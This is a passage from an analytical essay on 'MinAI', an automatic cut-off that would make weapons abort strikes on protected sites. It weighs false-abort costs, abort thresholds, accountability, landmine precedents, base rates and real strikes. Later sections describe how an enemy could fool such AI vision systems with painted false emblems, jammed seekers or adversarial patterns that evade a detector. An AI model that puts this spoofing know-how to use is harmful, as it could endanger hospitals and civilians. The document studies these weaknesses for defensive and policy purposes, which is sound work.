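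MinAI enforces only the legal minimum and leaves any mercy beyond that to people. The man on the parapet wore no emblem, was not wounded and had not surrendered, so nothing on MinAI's short list would have saved him. Shany and Shereshevsky consider a weapon that goes further, imitating human restraint by holding fire when the law would allow it to shoot. They accept that such a weapon would weaken their argument from the law, but they are less sure that it would weaken their argument from choice, since programmers would have scripted the restraint as well. If an army fitted MinAI to a weapon that selected its own targets, the weapon would spare hospitals but still shoot everyone it lawfully could, so the objection would stand.

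Shany and Shereshevsky also allow that results can outweigh their argument if autonomous weapons turn out to reduce suffering dramatically. Someone who accepts that exception for machines that kill should find it easier to accept a machine that can only hold fire. Letting a machine refuse to fire is therefore easier to justify morally than letting it kill, but this depends on the refusal being right. A wrong refusal takes away a lawful choice that someone may have been relying on.

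### When a refusal costs lives

A platoon about to be overrun might call for an air strike, only for the missile to abort because its camera has mistaken a red and white awning for a red cross. The enemy then reaches the platoon and kills ten soldiers. In another case, the target might be a rocket launcher aimed at a town, which fires and kills residents during the minutes it takes to send another missile. Both groups of victims would have lived if the first missile had not aborted.

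Governments take this kind of risk seriously, at least for their own troops. When the White House lifted restrictions on landmines in 2020, it said the previous policy could put American forces at a severe disadvantage, and that the president would not accept this risk to them. The claim was about a policy rather than an automatic device, and the White House gave no estimate of lives lost, but in both cases a limit on weapons protects some people and can expose others to harm.

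Defenders of MinAI could answer that killing is worse than letting die, but a false abort is more than a failure to rescue. Most people agree that drowning a child is worse than failing to rescue one, and Galliott and Scholz rely on something similar when they stress that MinAI will not take *active* steps against protected people. But the pilot was already rescuing the platoon when a device that someone else had designed stopped him. If a bystander cuts the rope while a lifeguard is hauling a swimmer ashore, we would say the bystander did more than let the swimmer drown.

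This comparison holds better when the party installing the device owns the weapon. An army that fits MinAI to its own missiles limits its own power to help its soldiers, and has presumably told them so, like a lifeguard service that decides in advance not to go out in certain seas. A government that requires a lock on every civilian's gun interferes with somebody else's defence. The asymmetry between refusing and killing is therefore stronger for an army's missiles than for a householder's rifle, even if both devices make the same mistake equally often.

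A small calculation shows what the asymmetry means for a designer, who has to choose how sure the missile must be before it aborts. Let *p* be the probability that the emblem is genuine, *H* the number of protected people the strike would kill, and *U* the number of people who would die undefended if the missile turned away. Let *k* be how many times worse it is to kill a protected person than to leave someone undefended. The abort does less harm, weighted in this way, when:

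*p* × *k* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *U*

If ten lives are at stake on each side, and killing people is as bad as failing to protect them, the missile should abort when its confidence in the emblem exceeds 50 per cent. If killing is four times worse, the threshold falls to 20 per cent. But if the strike would protect forty soldiers instead of ten, the threshold returns to 50 per cent, because the larger number of soldiers offsets the extra weight given to killing.

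Some people will refuse to put a number on *k* because they believe that killing patients is wrong whatever the consequences. That is an honourable view about deliberate attacks, but it is hard to apply to uncertain ones. If *k* were infinite, the missile would have to abort if there were any chance of a real emblem. No camera can completely rule one out, so even a strict designer has to set a threshold, or the missile could never strike anything.

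In most strikes *U* is probably close to zero. An ammunition store will still be there in an hour, so a false abort wastes a missile and some time. The difficult cases are strikes that people are depending on at that moment. With one fixed threshold, the same threshold would apply to the platoon and the ammunition store, which is a good reason to vary it with the mission, or to use a weapon without a cut-off when friendly troops are in immediate danger. Galliott and Scholz do not discuss this. A duty to fit MinAI to weapons for planned attacks on fixed targets is much easier to defend than a duty to fit it to every weapon.

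### Who answers for a false abort

The ICRC insists that people remain responsible for the use of force and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine or a computer program. It is addressing wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons, in which the user's uncertainty about the target weakens the link between intention and result. A false abort breaks that link completely, because the pilot intended to save the platoon and did everything that should have saved it.

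Most of the blame for the ten deaths belongs to the enemy who killed them, at least morally, and more clearly so if the enemy had painted a false red cross to trigger the abort. Misusing the emblem to shield fighters is a breach of the law in its own right. But the soldiers' families would also want to know why the missile turned away, and several people could owe them an answer:

- The engineers, if they knew that the software confused awnings with emblems and did not say so.
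- The officials who approved the weapon and chose its threshold, since they decided how many false aborts were acceptable.
- The commander, if another weapon was available and he knew this one was unreliable over a town full of awnings.

Perhaps none of them did anything wrong. If the officials chose a sensible threshold after honest tests, some false aborts were still bound to happen, and the platoon was unlucky. Societies accept that vaccines occasionally injure a healthy child, and many pay compensation without looking for a culprit. A government that required automatic aborts would have good reason to do the same, because it would have knowingly endangered a few of its own soldiers to protect other people.

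The law would probably help these families less than it helps the victims of an unlawful strike. An officer who deliberately attacks a hospital commits a war crime. The laws of war never require an attack on a lawful target, so they are unlikely to treat a failed attack as a crime against the soldiers who needed it. The families would have to rely on military discipline, compensation schemes or a claim against the manufacturer. This imbalance might also influence design. If a wrongful strike can lead to a trial but a wrongful abort only to an internal inquiry, officials have a personal reason to set the threshold for aborting low, even if a higher one would save more lives.

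Galliott and Scholz's log would help an inquiry into the abort, and their account of blame is also useful when MinAI fails to stop a strike it should have stopped. If an enemy disables the device so that a missile hits a hospital, that is a crime, but they argue that the main concern should be earlier neglect of the target's legal status. They treat the device as a backstop, so its failure does not excuse the people who should have checked that status. This seems right for a missed detection, but it offers no guidance on a false abort, where the planners checked correctly and the backstop itself caused the harm.

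### Skill and care

Moral deskilling is the gradual loss of the ability to make sound ethical decisions, which may happen when people leave those decisions to machines. Galliott and Scholz raise it as an objection to MaxAI. Operators who have relied on a machine for difficult decisions may no longer be able to make them when it fails, and an army may find it hard to go back to a simpler system.

They do not say why MinAI would be immune, but one possible defence is that planners using it still practise all the same judgements, and the device acts only after they have finished. Al-Ali replies in Verfassungsblog that legal systems already require technology that limits human agency, such as automatic emergency brakes, and that targeting civilians is unambiguously wrong. He is right that a soldier loses no valuable skill by being unable to shoot a child. His reply is less convincing for a planner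 who has to work out whether a building is still a hospital, because that judgement takes practice and patience.

Operators could become less careful much sooner than they become less skilled. The ICRC describes automation bias, the tendency to place too much confidence in a machine, and a "moral buffer", which arises when operators come to see the machine as a legitimate authority and shift responsibility on to it. A tired planner who knows that the missile will scan for red crosses may spend less time looking for them himself. If the missile does not abort, he may take this as confirmation that the target was lawful.

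A small increase in carelessness could cancel the benefit. Suppose, with invented figures, that an air force makes 100 wrongful strikes in a year, 10 on places that carry an emblem and 90 on people and buildings that carry none. MinAI stops eight of the 10, which leaves 92. If planners then become careless and make 9 per cent more mistakes of every kind, the total rises to just over 100 and the benefit is gone. The margin is thin because the device checks only for marked sites, while carelessness could affect every target. If planners became careless only about emblems, they would have to make five times as many mistakes of that kind to cancel the benefit.

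These figures are not evidence that planners would become careless. An experiment could test whether they would fairly cheaply. Researchers would give two groups of planners the same target files, some of which included a hidden clinic, and tell only one group that the missiles had a cut-off. If that group missed more clinics, the worry about carelessness would be justified.

An air force could also reduce planners' temptation to leave the checking to the missile by treating every correct abort as a planning failure and investigating it from the log, as airlines investigate near misses. The aborts would also show trainers which mistakes were common. Galliott and Scholz already propose the log, so this would need no new equipment, but the air force would have to be willing to examine its own errors.

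### Can a fail-safe make a bad weapon respectable?

Some opponents will worry mainly that the cut-off could lead governments to permit weapons they would otherwise have banned, since a robot that chooses its own targets sounds more acceptable if its makers can promise that it will never hit a hospital. The worry has some basis. Galliott and Scholz present MinAI partly as an answer to campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, and warn that a ban on AI in weapons might prevent humanitarian inventions. NDTV reports that the targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisages systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

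The simplest reply is that a country does not have to choose, because a treaty could forbid machines to select human targets and still allow a missile to abort a strike that people had ordered. That would meet the campaigners' complaint, as Galliott and Scholz quote it, that machines will decide "who lives and dies". This answers the argument well, but it leaves open how governments behave once they have a fail-safe to point to. Galliott and Scholz themselves raise a precedent in a note. They write that the United States never joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines and instead chose a technical solution, mines that destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

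A self-destructing mine contains a timer that blows it up. If the timer fails, the mine should still stop working once an essential part, such as the battery, runs down. Amended Protocol II, the 1996 agreement on mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 mines that only just met this standard, 1,000 would remain after 30 days and ten could still explode when stepped on after 120 days.

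The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa treaty, makes no exception for self-destructing mines. *Understanding Landmines* (2020), by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobby group in Washington, quotes the definition of an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which still applies to a mine with a timer. According to the legal website Just Security, the treaty covers self-destructing mines because they too endanger civilians. While active, such a mine will kill a child as readily as a soldier, and when its timer runs out it explodes even if someone is walking past.

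The evidence on how well the timers work in the field is poor. In 2020 the Pentagon said there was only a 6 in 1 million chance that an American mine would still be active after its set period. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine that favours military restraint, says that the "smart mines" American forces used in the 1991 Gulf War failed at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had claimed. We can't tell from that ratio alone how many mines were left. If the claimed rate was 6 in 1 million, the actual rate would be 900 in 1 million, just inside the protocol's limit of one in 1,000. The two figures also may not measure the same thing, since a mine that fails to destroy itself can still go dead when its battery does. This distinction is little help to a farmer, because a dead mine is still full of explosive and looks the same as a live one. There is reason to doubt the official figure, but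 not enough evidence to replace it with another precise one.

American policy is a better test of whether the fail-safe made mines respectable. From 2011, US forces could use only anti-personnel mines that self-destruct and self-deactivate. The Obama administration went further and ruled out anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula. When the Trump administration cancelled this policy in 2020, the Department of War said one distinction in the old rules was unnecessary because every mine in its operational stock now had safety features. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, the Biden administration promised in 2022 not to develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines. Mutalov (2024) reports in *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* that the administration changed its policy two years later and approved supplying them to Ukraine. Supporters of the transfer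 argued that the mines were safer because they destroyed themselves, according to the Friends Committee on National Legislation.

The policy changed again on 2 December 2025, when a memorandum from the Department of War (2025) replaced the Biden-era rules with an interim policy. American forces may still use only mines that self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up to deactivate them. But the policy sets no express geographic limits, and regional commanders can themselves authorise the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances. The memorandum says that mines that reliably destroy and deactivate themselves in good time "appropriately mitigate humanitarian risks". It also called for a permanent policy within 90 days, or by early March 2026. In April Human Rights Watch was still asking, in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026), what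 the current policy was, and no replacement appears to have become public by late 2026.

Officials have repeatedly used the fail-safe as a reason to relax other limits. Galliott and Scholz had argued that self-destructing mines are much less of a problem in clearly marked, confined areas such as the Korean Demilitarised Zone. Officials kept the self-destruct timer through every change of policy but dropped the restriction to such areas.

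The memorandum gives military reasons first, including a dangerous security environment and the need to slow an enemy that may be more numerous, so the timer should not be assumed to have caused the relaxation. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) records that five European countries left the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 and 2026. Fear of Russia is a more likely reason than faith in timers. Permission to use mines also did not lead straight to their use. Just Security notes that when the Obama policy was announced, the United States had used a single anti-personnel munition since 1991, in Afghanistan in 2002. More recently, American forces may have used a different type, anti-vehicle mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* quotes a finding by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines that they may have scattered these in or near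 populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

The fail-safe did not persuade everyone either. The treaty still binds 162 countries, and it bans self-destructing anti-personnel mines along with the older kind. Human Rights Watch reports that one of those countries, Ukraine, has acquired, produced and used new anti-personnel mines in violation of its obligations. The timers have probably also done some good. Mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and at least 84 per cent were civilians. If every army that used mines had switched to ones that went dead within months, fewer people would be stepping on them years later. An opponent of self-destructing mines has to weigh that benefit against the chance that the timers make governments more willing to use mines.

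The comparison with MinAI is imperfect because the two devices fix different faults. A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous but doesn't help it distinguish a soldier from a child. MinAI is meant to make that sort of distinction, in a weapon that people have already aimed at a particular target. Armies already use guided missiles, and most are lawful, so MinAI would add a safeguard with little risk of making an objectionable weapon seem respectable. The parallel with mines would be much closer for a drone that hunted for people on its own, because the fail-safe would leave the main objection unanswered while giving officials something reassuring to say. A government could show good faith by fitting the cut-off and keeping all its existing limits on where, when and by whose authority the weapon could be used.

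## How often would a cut-off be wrong, and could an enemy exploit it?

A cut-off that is 99.9 per cent accurate can still be wrong most of the times it acts, if the condition it looks for is rare enough. A tiny error rate among the ordinary cases then produces more false alarms than there are real cases to find. The share of all checked cases in which the condition occurs is called the base rate. Armed forces do not seem to publish the figures needed to calculate this for missiles, but American agencies publish them for drunk driving.

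### Drunk drivers among 227 billion trips

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has to write a rule requiring new cars to detect drunk drivers and stop them. Its 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving, or about one trip in 1,800.

Imagine that every car had a device that was right 99.9 per cent of the time, with drunk and sober drivers alike. In a year it would:

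- stop nearly all of the 127 million drunken trips, and miss about 127,000;
- stop about 227 million sober trips as well, because one in every 1,000 would set it off.

Only 36 per cent of the trips the device stopped would have had a drunk driver. Most drivers might still find it tolerable, because it would stop a person who never drank a little less than once a year. That estimate assumes 2.44 trips a day, the average for American drivers according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey 2022*.

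NHTSA expects 99.9 per cent accuracy to lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both kinds, but does not show its working. Applied to every trip, the numbers it cites give 227 million false aborts. NHTSA's lower range would fit if only a tenth of trips were in cars with the device, which would give about 23 million false aborts, or if sober drivers set it off much less often than once in 1,000 trips.

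The two estimates come from different surveys and were not designed to be combined. The number of trips is a projection from a 2022 survey, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey 2023* (2024) raised it slightly, to 229 billion. The number of drunken trips comes from a 2020 survey for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which asked adults how often in the past 30 days they had driven after "perhaps too much to drink". Statisticians multiplied the answers by 12, and CDC now gives the total as 125 million. Some of these drivers were probably under the legal limit, and other drivers will have been over it without knowing or admitting it. If the true number of drunken trips were four times as high, 69 per cent of the stops would be right, but about 227 million would still be wrong.

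The errors would probably not fall evenly across drivers, because it is harder for a sensor to distinguish a driver at 0.07 per cent from one at the legal limit of 0.08 than to recognise one who has drunk nothing. NHTSA says the error rate around the limit is still unacceptably high. The public might forgive false aborts more easily if most of them happened to people who had been drinking, but not quite enough to break the law.

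A second test would help a great deal if the errors were independent. Only one sober trip in a million would fail both tests, which would reduce the false aborts to about 227,000, and the device would still catch 99.8 per cent of drunk drivers. But the cause of an error often persists. A sober woman driving three drunk friends home might fail the second test as well as the first, because the air in the car has not changed.

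All of this assumes a device that does not exist yet. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to be even close to 99.9 per cent accurate, and no car in production can detect whether a driver is over the limit unless the driver does something, such as blow into a tube.

### An invented air campaign

The same arithmetic applies to a weapon. Suppose that in a made-up campaign of 10,000 strikes, 50 of the targets have an unexpected protected object, such as an ambulance that arrived after launch. If the missiles detect 90 per cent of these objects and raise a false alarm at 2 per cent of the other targets, they would correctly abort 45 strikes and fail to abort the other five. They would also abort 199 of the 9,950 lawful strikes, so fewer than one in five aborts would be correct.

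| Invented campaign of 10,000 strikes | Right aborts | Missed detections | False aborts | Share of aborts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 protected objects, 2% false alarms | 45 | 5 | 199 | 18% |
| 50 protected objects, 0.2% false alarms | 45 | 5 | 20 | 69% |
| 500 protected objects, 2% false alarms | 450 | 50 | 190 | 70% |

Even in the first row, the device cuts the number of wrongful strikes from 50 to five while blocking about 2 per cent of the lawful ones. But four out of five aborts that pilots experienced would be mistakes, so they might press their commanders to switch the device off.

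The last row shows that the same missile would look much more reliable in a war where protected objects turned up ten times as often. A manufacturer could therefore give a flattering impression without lying. If engineers tested the missile on images of which half contained a red cross, 98 per cent of its alarms would be right. With the same software, the figure would be 18 per cent on the battlefield in the first row.

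### The point at which a missile should abort

Whether 199 false aborts are a fair price for 45 right ones depends on how bad each mistake is. The comparison used earlier for the platoon that needs an air strike works for any kind of cost. If *p* is again the probability that the protected object is really there, *C* is the cost of a false abort and *H* is now the total harm of a wrongful strike, aborting is better when:

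*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides and dividing by *C* + *H* turns this into a threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a false abort, the missile should abort whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. In the first row of the table, *p* is 18 per cent after an alarm, so the missile should abort even though most of these aborts will be wrong. It should ignore the alarm only if a wrongful strike is less than about 4.4 times as bad as a false abort.

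Designers could easily put the wrong number into this rule. Image software's confidence rating depends on how common protected objects were in its training images, whereas *p* must reflect how rare they are at real targets. Suppose half the training images showed red crosses, and the software gives a rating of 30 per cent. In the invented campaign, the real probability would be about 0.2 per cent. A missile that compared the raw rating with a threshold of 10 per cent would abort, when by its designers' own values it should strike.

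NHTSA estimates that deaths in crashes involving alcohol impairment cost American society about $165 billion in 2023. Spread over 127 million drunken trips, that is about $1,300 a trip, which can stand for *H* in the formula. If a false abort costs a sober driver $100, for a taxi and a late start at work, a device is worthwhile when more than about 7 per cent of its stops are right. The imaginary device's stops are right 36 per cent of the time, so it would remain worthwhile until a false abort cost about $730.

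This result is surprisingly favourable for a device that is wrong nearly two times out of three. The estimate leaves out injuries, which would make the device look better still, and it assumes that drunk drivers whom the car stopped would not borrow another one. The average also obscures a few false aborts that would be disasters, such as a car that will not start for someone fleeing an attacker. Most of the people who bear the false aborts are not the people who benefit. According to CDC, 59 per cent of those who died in drunk-driving crashes in 2022 were the drunk drivers themselves. A voter who counted only the other victims would put the break-even cost at roughly $300.

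### Why a missile has no single error rate

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that weapons have no reliability independent of their use, and suggests asking how reliable a system is for a particular task in the hands of a particular user. Even the rate at which a rifle jams depends on whether the user is in a temperate forest or a sandy desert, and on whether he is a trained marine who keeps the sand out. On this view, a missile's 90 per cent detection rate, unlike its weight, depends on where and by whom the missile is used.

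A red-cross detector's accuracy could depend more on the surroundings than on the software. It might do well over a snowy plain and badly over a market full of red awnings. Accuracy also depends on the type of sensor. CNA, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US Navy, reports in its briefing *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* that modern battlefield sensors are tuned to infrared, which makes coloured symbols harder to see. A missile might therefore fail to detect a large, clean and properly displayed red cross because its camera recorded heat instead of colour.

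Distance is another problem. An ordinary camera can see for kilometres, but Hinck and colleagues estimate that signs and symbols are useful for recognition only within about 100 metres. A missile travelling at 250 metres per second covers that in less than half a second. Their figures are rough, and a cross covering a hospital roof would surely be visible from much further away than an armband. An army would need separate error rates for roofs, vehicles and people, in daylight and darkness, before it could set a sensible threshold for any of them.

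### Real strikes that a cut-off might have stopped

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship, which circles its target and fires cannon from its side, attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Doctors Without Borders, the charity that ran the hospital, says that 42 people died, including 14 of its staff. Afghan forces had asked for a strike on a building that the Taliban occupied, and the American special forces with them supported the request, according to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016). Gawker, citing the military's findings, reported that the crew mistook the hospital for that building, which was 400 metres away.

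The official inquiry blamed human errors "compounded by process and equipment failures". KPBS (2016) reports that the inquiry did not regard the attack as a war crime because it found no intention to hit a protected site. The charity disagreed, and the president of its Belgian section said it was incomprehensible that nobody had called off the attack.

A cut-off that looked for a red cross might not have helped, because of the colour and distance problems described above. One that checked locations would have had a much better chance. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* says that American commanders had received the hospital's coordinates well before the attack. If the gunship's fire-control computer had also held them, it could have locked the guns as soon as the crew aimed at the hospital. An even simpler check would have compared the guns' aim point with the target the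 crew had orders to hit, and warned that the two were 400 metres apart. This check would have needed only accurate coordinates for the Taliban building, not artificial intelligence.

Galliott and Scholz's MinAI design blocks a strike only when a protected object is unexpected, and Kunduz also shows that "unexpected" is ambiguous. The crew did not expect a hospital, but other people in the same military knew exactly where it was. If "expected" means that somebody on the attacker's side knew about the site, MinAI would have let the gunship fire. To prevent an attack like this one, "expected" has to mean that someone has looked at the site and recorded a decision to attack it anyway.

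The gunship fired for about 30 minutes, while the charity's officials telephoned and emailed American commanders to beg them to stop. A cut-off would have had that long to work, and one that detected the hospital after ten minutes might still have saved lives. A pause would also have caused little disruption, because a circling aircraft can hold fire for a minute and then resume. In the formula, *C* would usually be small and the threshold for a pause correspondingly low. A missile's cut-off would have to make a single decision within seconds, with no chance to reverse it.

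An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 had a different cause. It killed ten civilians, including children, and the military later called it a tragic mistake. The Air Force Inspector General concluded that a lack of high-resolution video played a part (Marguiles 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). An emblem detector would presumably have found nothing, since civilians wear no general mark, and a list of hospitals would not have helped either. To stop this strike, a machine would have had to recognise that the people were civilians, probably from the same poor video that misled the humans.

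### What 2,000 incidents suggest

Two strikes are too few to show what is typical. The best evidence comes from Larry Lewis, who has spent much of his career at CNA studying why armed forces kill civilians by accident. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) draws on about 2,000 real incidents.

In about half the incidents in which civilians died in Afghanistan, the target itself turned out to be civilian. American commanders had assumed that civilians usually died because they were close to a genuine military target. Lewis and Ilachinski call these mistakes misidentification, and point out that a precise bomb doesn't prevent them, since it hits exactly what its users wrongly believe to be the enemy. When the target was a genuine military one, one of the leading causes of civilian deaths was people or vehicles moving into the area too late for the operator to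 react. Drone operators made this more likely by zooming in on the target just before they fired.

Lewis and Ilachinski suggest four jobs for AI as a starting point: detecting people who arrive near a target, spotting changes since planners estimated the likely civilian harm, noticing when a drone has switched from following an enemy's car to following a different one, and recognising protective emblems that the operators missed. They say field experiments by the Australian armed forces showed that emblem recognition was useful, but they give no error rates.

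All four are alerts to a person, and only the last resembles MinAI's main trigger. How much MinAI could achieve depends partly on how many of the 2,000 incidents involved a visible emblem or a registered site. That number is unclear, but the emphasis on misidentified civilians and late arrivals suggests a minority, perhaps a small one. A device that aborted when anyone walked into view would address more of the deaths, but it would also have a much higher false-alarm rate because people often walk past lawful targets.

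Lewis's group measured the share of strikes that harmed civilians, which is close to the base rate that designers of cut-offs would need. In January 2011 it noticed that this share was rising for several types of operation in Afghanistan. It told the international force, which changed its methods, and the share came back down. An air force that wanted to fit cut-offs could keep a similar record of unexpected hospitals, ambulances and surrenders, and use it to set the thresholds.

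The group's work also includes an example of a safety measure that seemed obviously good but backfired. Troops in Afghanistan stopped firing warning shots because a few had hit civilians. Overall harm to civilians then rose, because soldiers at checkpoints had lost one of their only ways to make drivers stop, and they shot at cars that did not. A cut-off could also backfire if, for example, crews responded to false aborts by choosing older, less accurate bombs without one.

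### False emblems

So far the errors have been accidents. An enemy who knows how the cut-off works can try to cause errors deliberately, and the easiest way is to paint a red cross on a military target.

Galliott and Scholz leave known false emblems to the planners, and think the deception could even help the attacker. Analysts could send the Red Cross a list of the emblems they had seen and ask which ones it did not recognise, and aircraft watching a wide area might see people putting up new ones. This could work for buildings but is less promising for lorries, and the Red Cross may not know about medical units run by armies. The Red Cross might also refuse to help one side decide what to bomb, since it depends on both sides believing it is neutral.

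An enemy gains more from a false cross if the target can move. If a missile turns away from an ammunition store, planners can find the reason in its log, investigate, record the emblem as one they expect and send a second missile, so the enemy gains a day or two. A rocket launcher that moves every hour could gain the same protection each time it moves.

The greater danger is to real hospitals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air force's missiles encounter 100 unexpected red crosses in a month and 90 of them are genuine. The enemy then paints crosses on 900 military lorries. Only 9 per cent of the crosses are now genuine, which is below the 10 per cent threshold in the example above. A missile that followed the formula exactly would start to strike red crosses, including the 90 real ones. The air force could refuse to lower its estimate of *p*, and it would have good moral reasons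 to do so, but the 900 lorries would then be safe from its missiles. Soldiers face the same dilemma, but a cut-off makes it worse because it reacts in the same way every time, so the enemy can predict exactly how it will respond to a painted cross.

Physical attacks on the device are harder to assess. Galliott and Scholz argue that if people at the target damage a missile's seeker to defend themselves, they are not behaving as a humanitarian site would, so the missile no longer needs its cut-off. This overlooks interference by people who are not at the target. An army might dazzle or jam every seeker over a town to protect its barracks, and a missile heading for the town's clinic by mistake would then be unable to detect the clinic's emblem, even though the medical staff had done nothing hostile.

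### Altered images and the stop-sign dispute

A small, carefully designed change to an image can make a neural network give a completely different answer, even though a person may not notice the change. Researchers call such images adversarial examples, and some also work when the change is made to a physical object instead of a computer file.

Galliott and Scholz identify two ways to deceive MinAI. An enemy could mark a weapons store with a pattern that a missile reads as a red cross but that people cannot see. This would cause a false abort, and investigators would have little evidence of misuse because their photographs would show no emblem. Alternatively, someone could mark a genuine emblem in a way that looks like weathering but stops the missile from recognising it.

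In the best-known experiment, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues added marks resembling wear and tear to stop signs, and a neural network classified every one as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Jiajun Lu and colleagues then tried the altered signs on a different type of system, which recognised them all as stop signs.

Both results can be true, because the first team tested a classifier and the second tested a detector. A classifier labels a picture of a single object, while a detector must first find the object in a whole scene. Galliott and Scholz describe the criticism that the first team cropped its pictures perfectly by hand and rescaled them before giving them to the classifier, which no camera on a moving vehicle could do. A missile would need a detector, so they take the second result as the better guide. They find it hard to imagine a pattern that would fool a detector from every angle and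 distance and in every light, but say this needs more research.

Their point about realism is good, but the second experiment proves less than they would like. The marks on those signs were designed to fool a classifier, so we can't infer from a detector's resistance to them how it would cope with marks designed to fool detectors. A serious enemy would design marks for the system it faced. An attacker also doesn't need a pattern that works from every angle and distance. Missiles tend to approach from above, and a pattern that worked for the last two seconds of one kind of approach might be enough.

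Galliott and Scholz propose sharing the software and training images partly so that researchers can find and fix weaknesses. Cryptographers have long favoured openness for this reason, but a good code stays secure when everyone knows how it works because the user also has a secret key. An image detector has no key, so if the software were public, an enemy could try thousands of patterns on a laptop and paint only the one that worked. Openness might still be worth it because it would expose faults that a manufacturer might prefer to hide. But the case for it is weaker than Galliott and Scholz suggest, and it would be sensible to keep at least the final version in each weapon secret.

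The owner is the person most likely to try to defeat a cut-off in a car or civilian gun. Pilots do not want to bomb hospitals, so they have no motive to blind a missile's camera, but drunk drivers want to get home. They have hours alone with the sensor and may be able to cover it, open a window or ask a sober friend to start the engine. Tests on volunteers who were not trying to cheat would therefore overstate how many drunk drivers the device would stop.

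### Emblems that a weapon can verify

A painted cross is easy to forge because anyone can paint one. Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that sends out radio signals as well, across several frequencies, so that a weapon can check whether it is genuine. They published a first version as Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, and revised it the following year. For a hospital, it would work like this:

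1. A beacon at the hospital sends out a radar signal that carries its position and a secure code.
2. The weapon picks up the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the beacon.
3. It asks a database whether there is a registered protected site at that position.
4. It sends a short radio query to a tag at the hospital, similar to the tags that open office doors, and waits for a reply.
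5. If the reply arrives, the weapon stops its attack and steers away.

If one of these steps fails, perhaps because the weapon cannot reach the database, Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could decide. The signals travel at the speed of light, so a weapon and a hospital might be in contact up to 30 seconds before impact. That is much longer than the eight seconds in the earlier example of a missile looking for a painted cross, and it might give some people in the building time to get out.

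The beacon's main advantage is that it would almost eliminate the 199 false aborts in the invented campaign, because an awning cannot send a secure code by accident. Any that remained would be due to misuse. But beacons protect only the places that have them. If 30 of the 50 protected objects had working beacons, the missiles would abort 30 strikes correctly, compared with 45 for the camera. Which is better again depends on *C* and *H*. Switching from the beacon to the camera would save 15 more protected sites but abort 199 lawful strikes, so it would be worthwhile only if a wrongful strike were more than about 13 times as bad as a false abort.

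An enemy could still steal a beacon and put it on an ammunition store. Checking the database should reveal this if the beacon belongs to a hospital, which has a fixed position, but not if it belongs to an ambulance. The system also needs satellite navigation and a link to the database, and armies routinely jam both.

A beacon could attract an attack. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* describes anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in front of them and generally cannot tell a civilian transmitter from a military one. A hospital that switched on a powerful radar beacon might draw in such a missile, unless the missile's makers had fitted it with the new check. No emblem protects a hospital from an enemy who wants to destroy it, and a beacon would only confirm the hospital's location to an attacker who already had it. Hinck and colleagues mention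 attacks on medical sites whose coordinates the attackers already had, including a hospital at al-Atareb in Syria in 2021.

The 2023 version proposes a much more radical approach for people on the move. Wounded soldiers cannot carry radar beacons, so Hinck and colleagues suggest putting a radio tag in every portable weapon in the world and having autonomous weapons treat anyone without a tag as protected. Civilians would then be safe without doing anything. But a fighter could gain the same protection by removing the tag from his rifle, and armies that expected their enemies to do this would soon stop respecting the rule. Hinck and colleagues acknowledge that every nation would have to take part and that every existing weapon would need a tag.

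The emblem for hospitals is more realistic, but it is still only a design. Weapons would need extra receivers, which Hinck and colleagues think international standards could require for new models. Armies would have to refit or retire their older weapons. Somebody would also have to run the database and decide who received the codes.

A register of protected sites could be useful sooner, because it needs no beacons. In 2023 CNA described one that the American aid agency USAID was developing. Hospitals and aid groups would enter their own locations, and armed forces would load them directly into their targeting computers. The register would use a blockchain, a shared record that users can add to but not secretly alter, so investigators could later find out what an army had known and when. The United States closed USAID in 2025, and it is unclear whether anyone has taken over the project.

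## Who should have the last word when a weapon refuses?

Article 57(2)(b) of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once they can see that the target is not military or is specially protected by law, or that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. A missile that turns away from an unexpected red cross produces the result this rule requires. But a commander might look at the missile's image, conclude that the cross is an awning, and want the strike to go ahead.

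### Can a machine fulfil the duty to cancel?

An international Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has spent years drafting possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its *Rolling text* of December 2025 states that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". So if a missile fails to abort, the people who launched it may have broken the law, but the missile itself has not.

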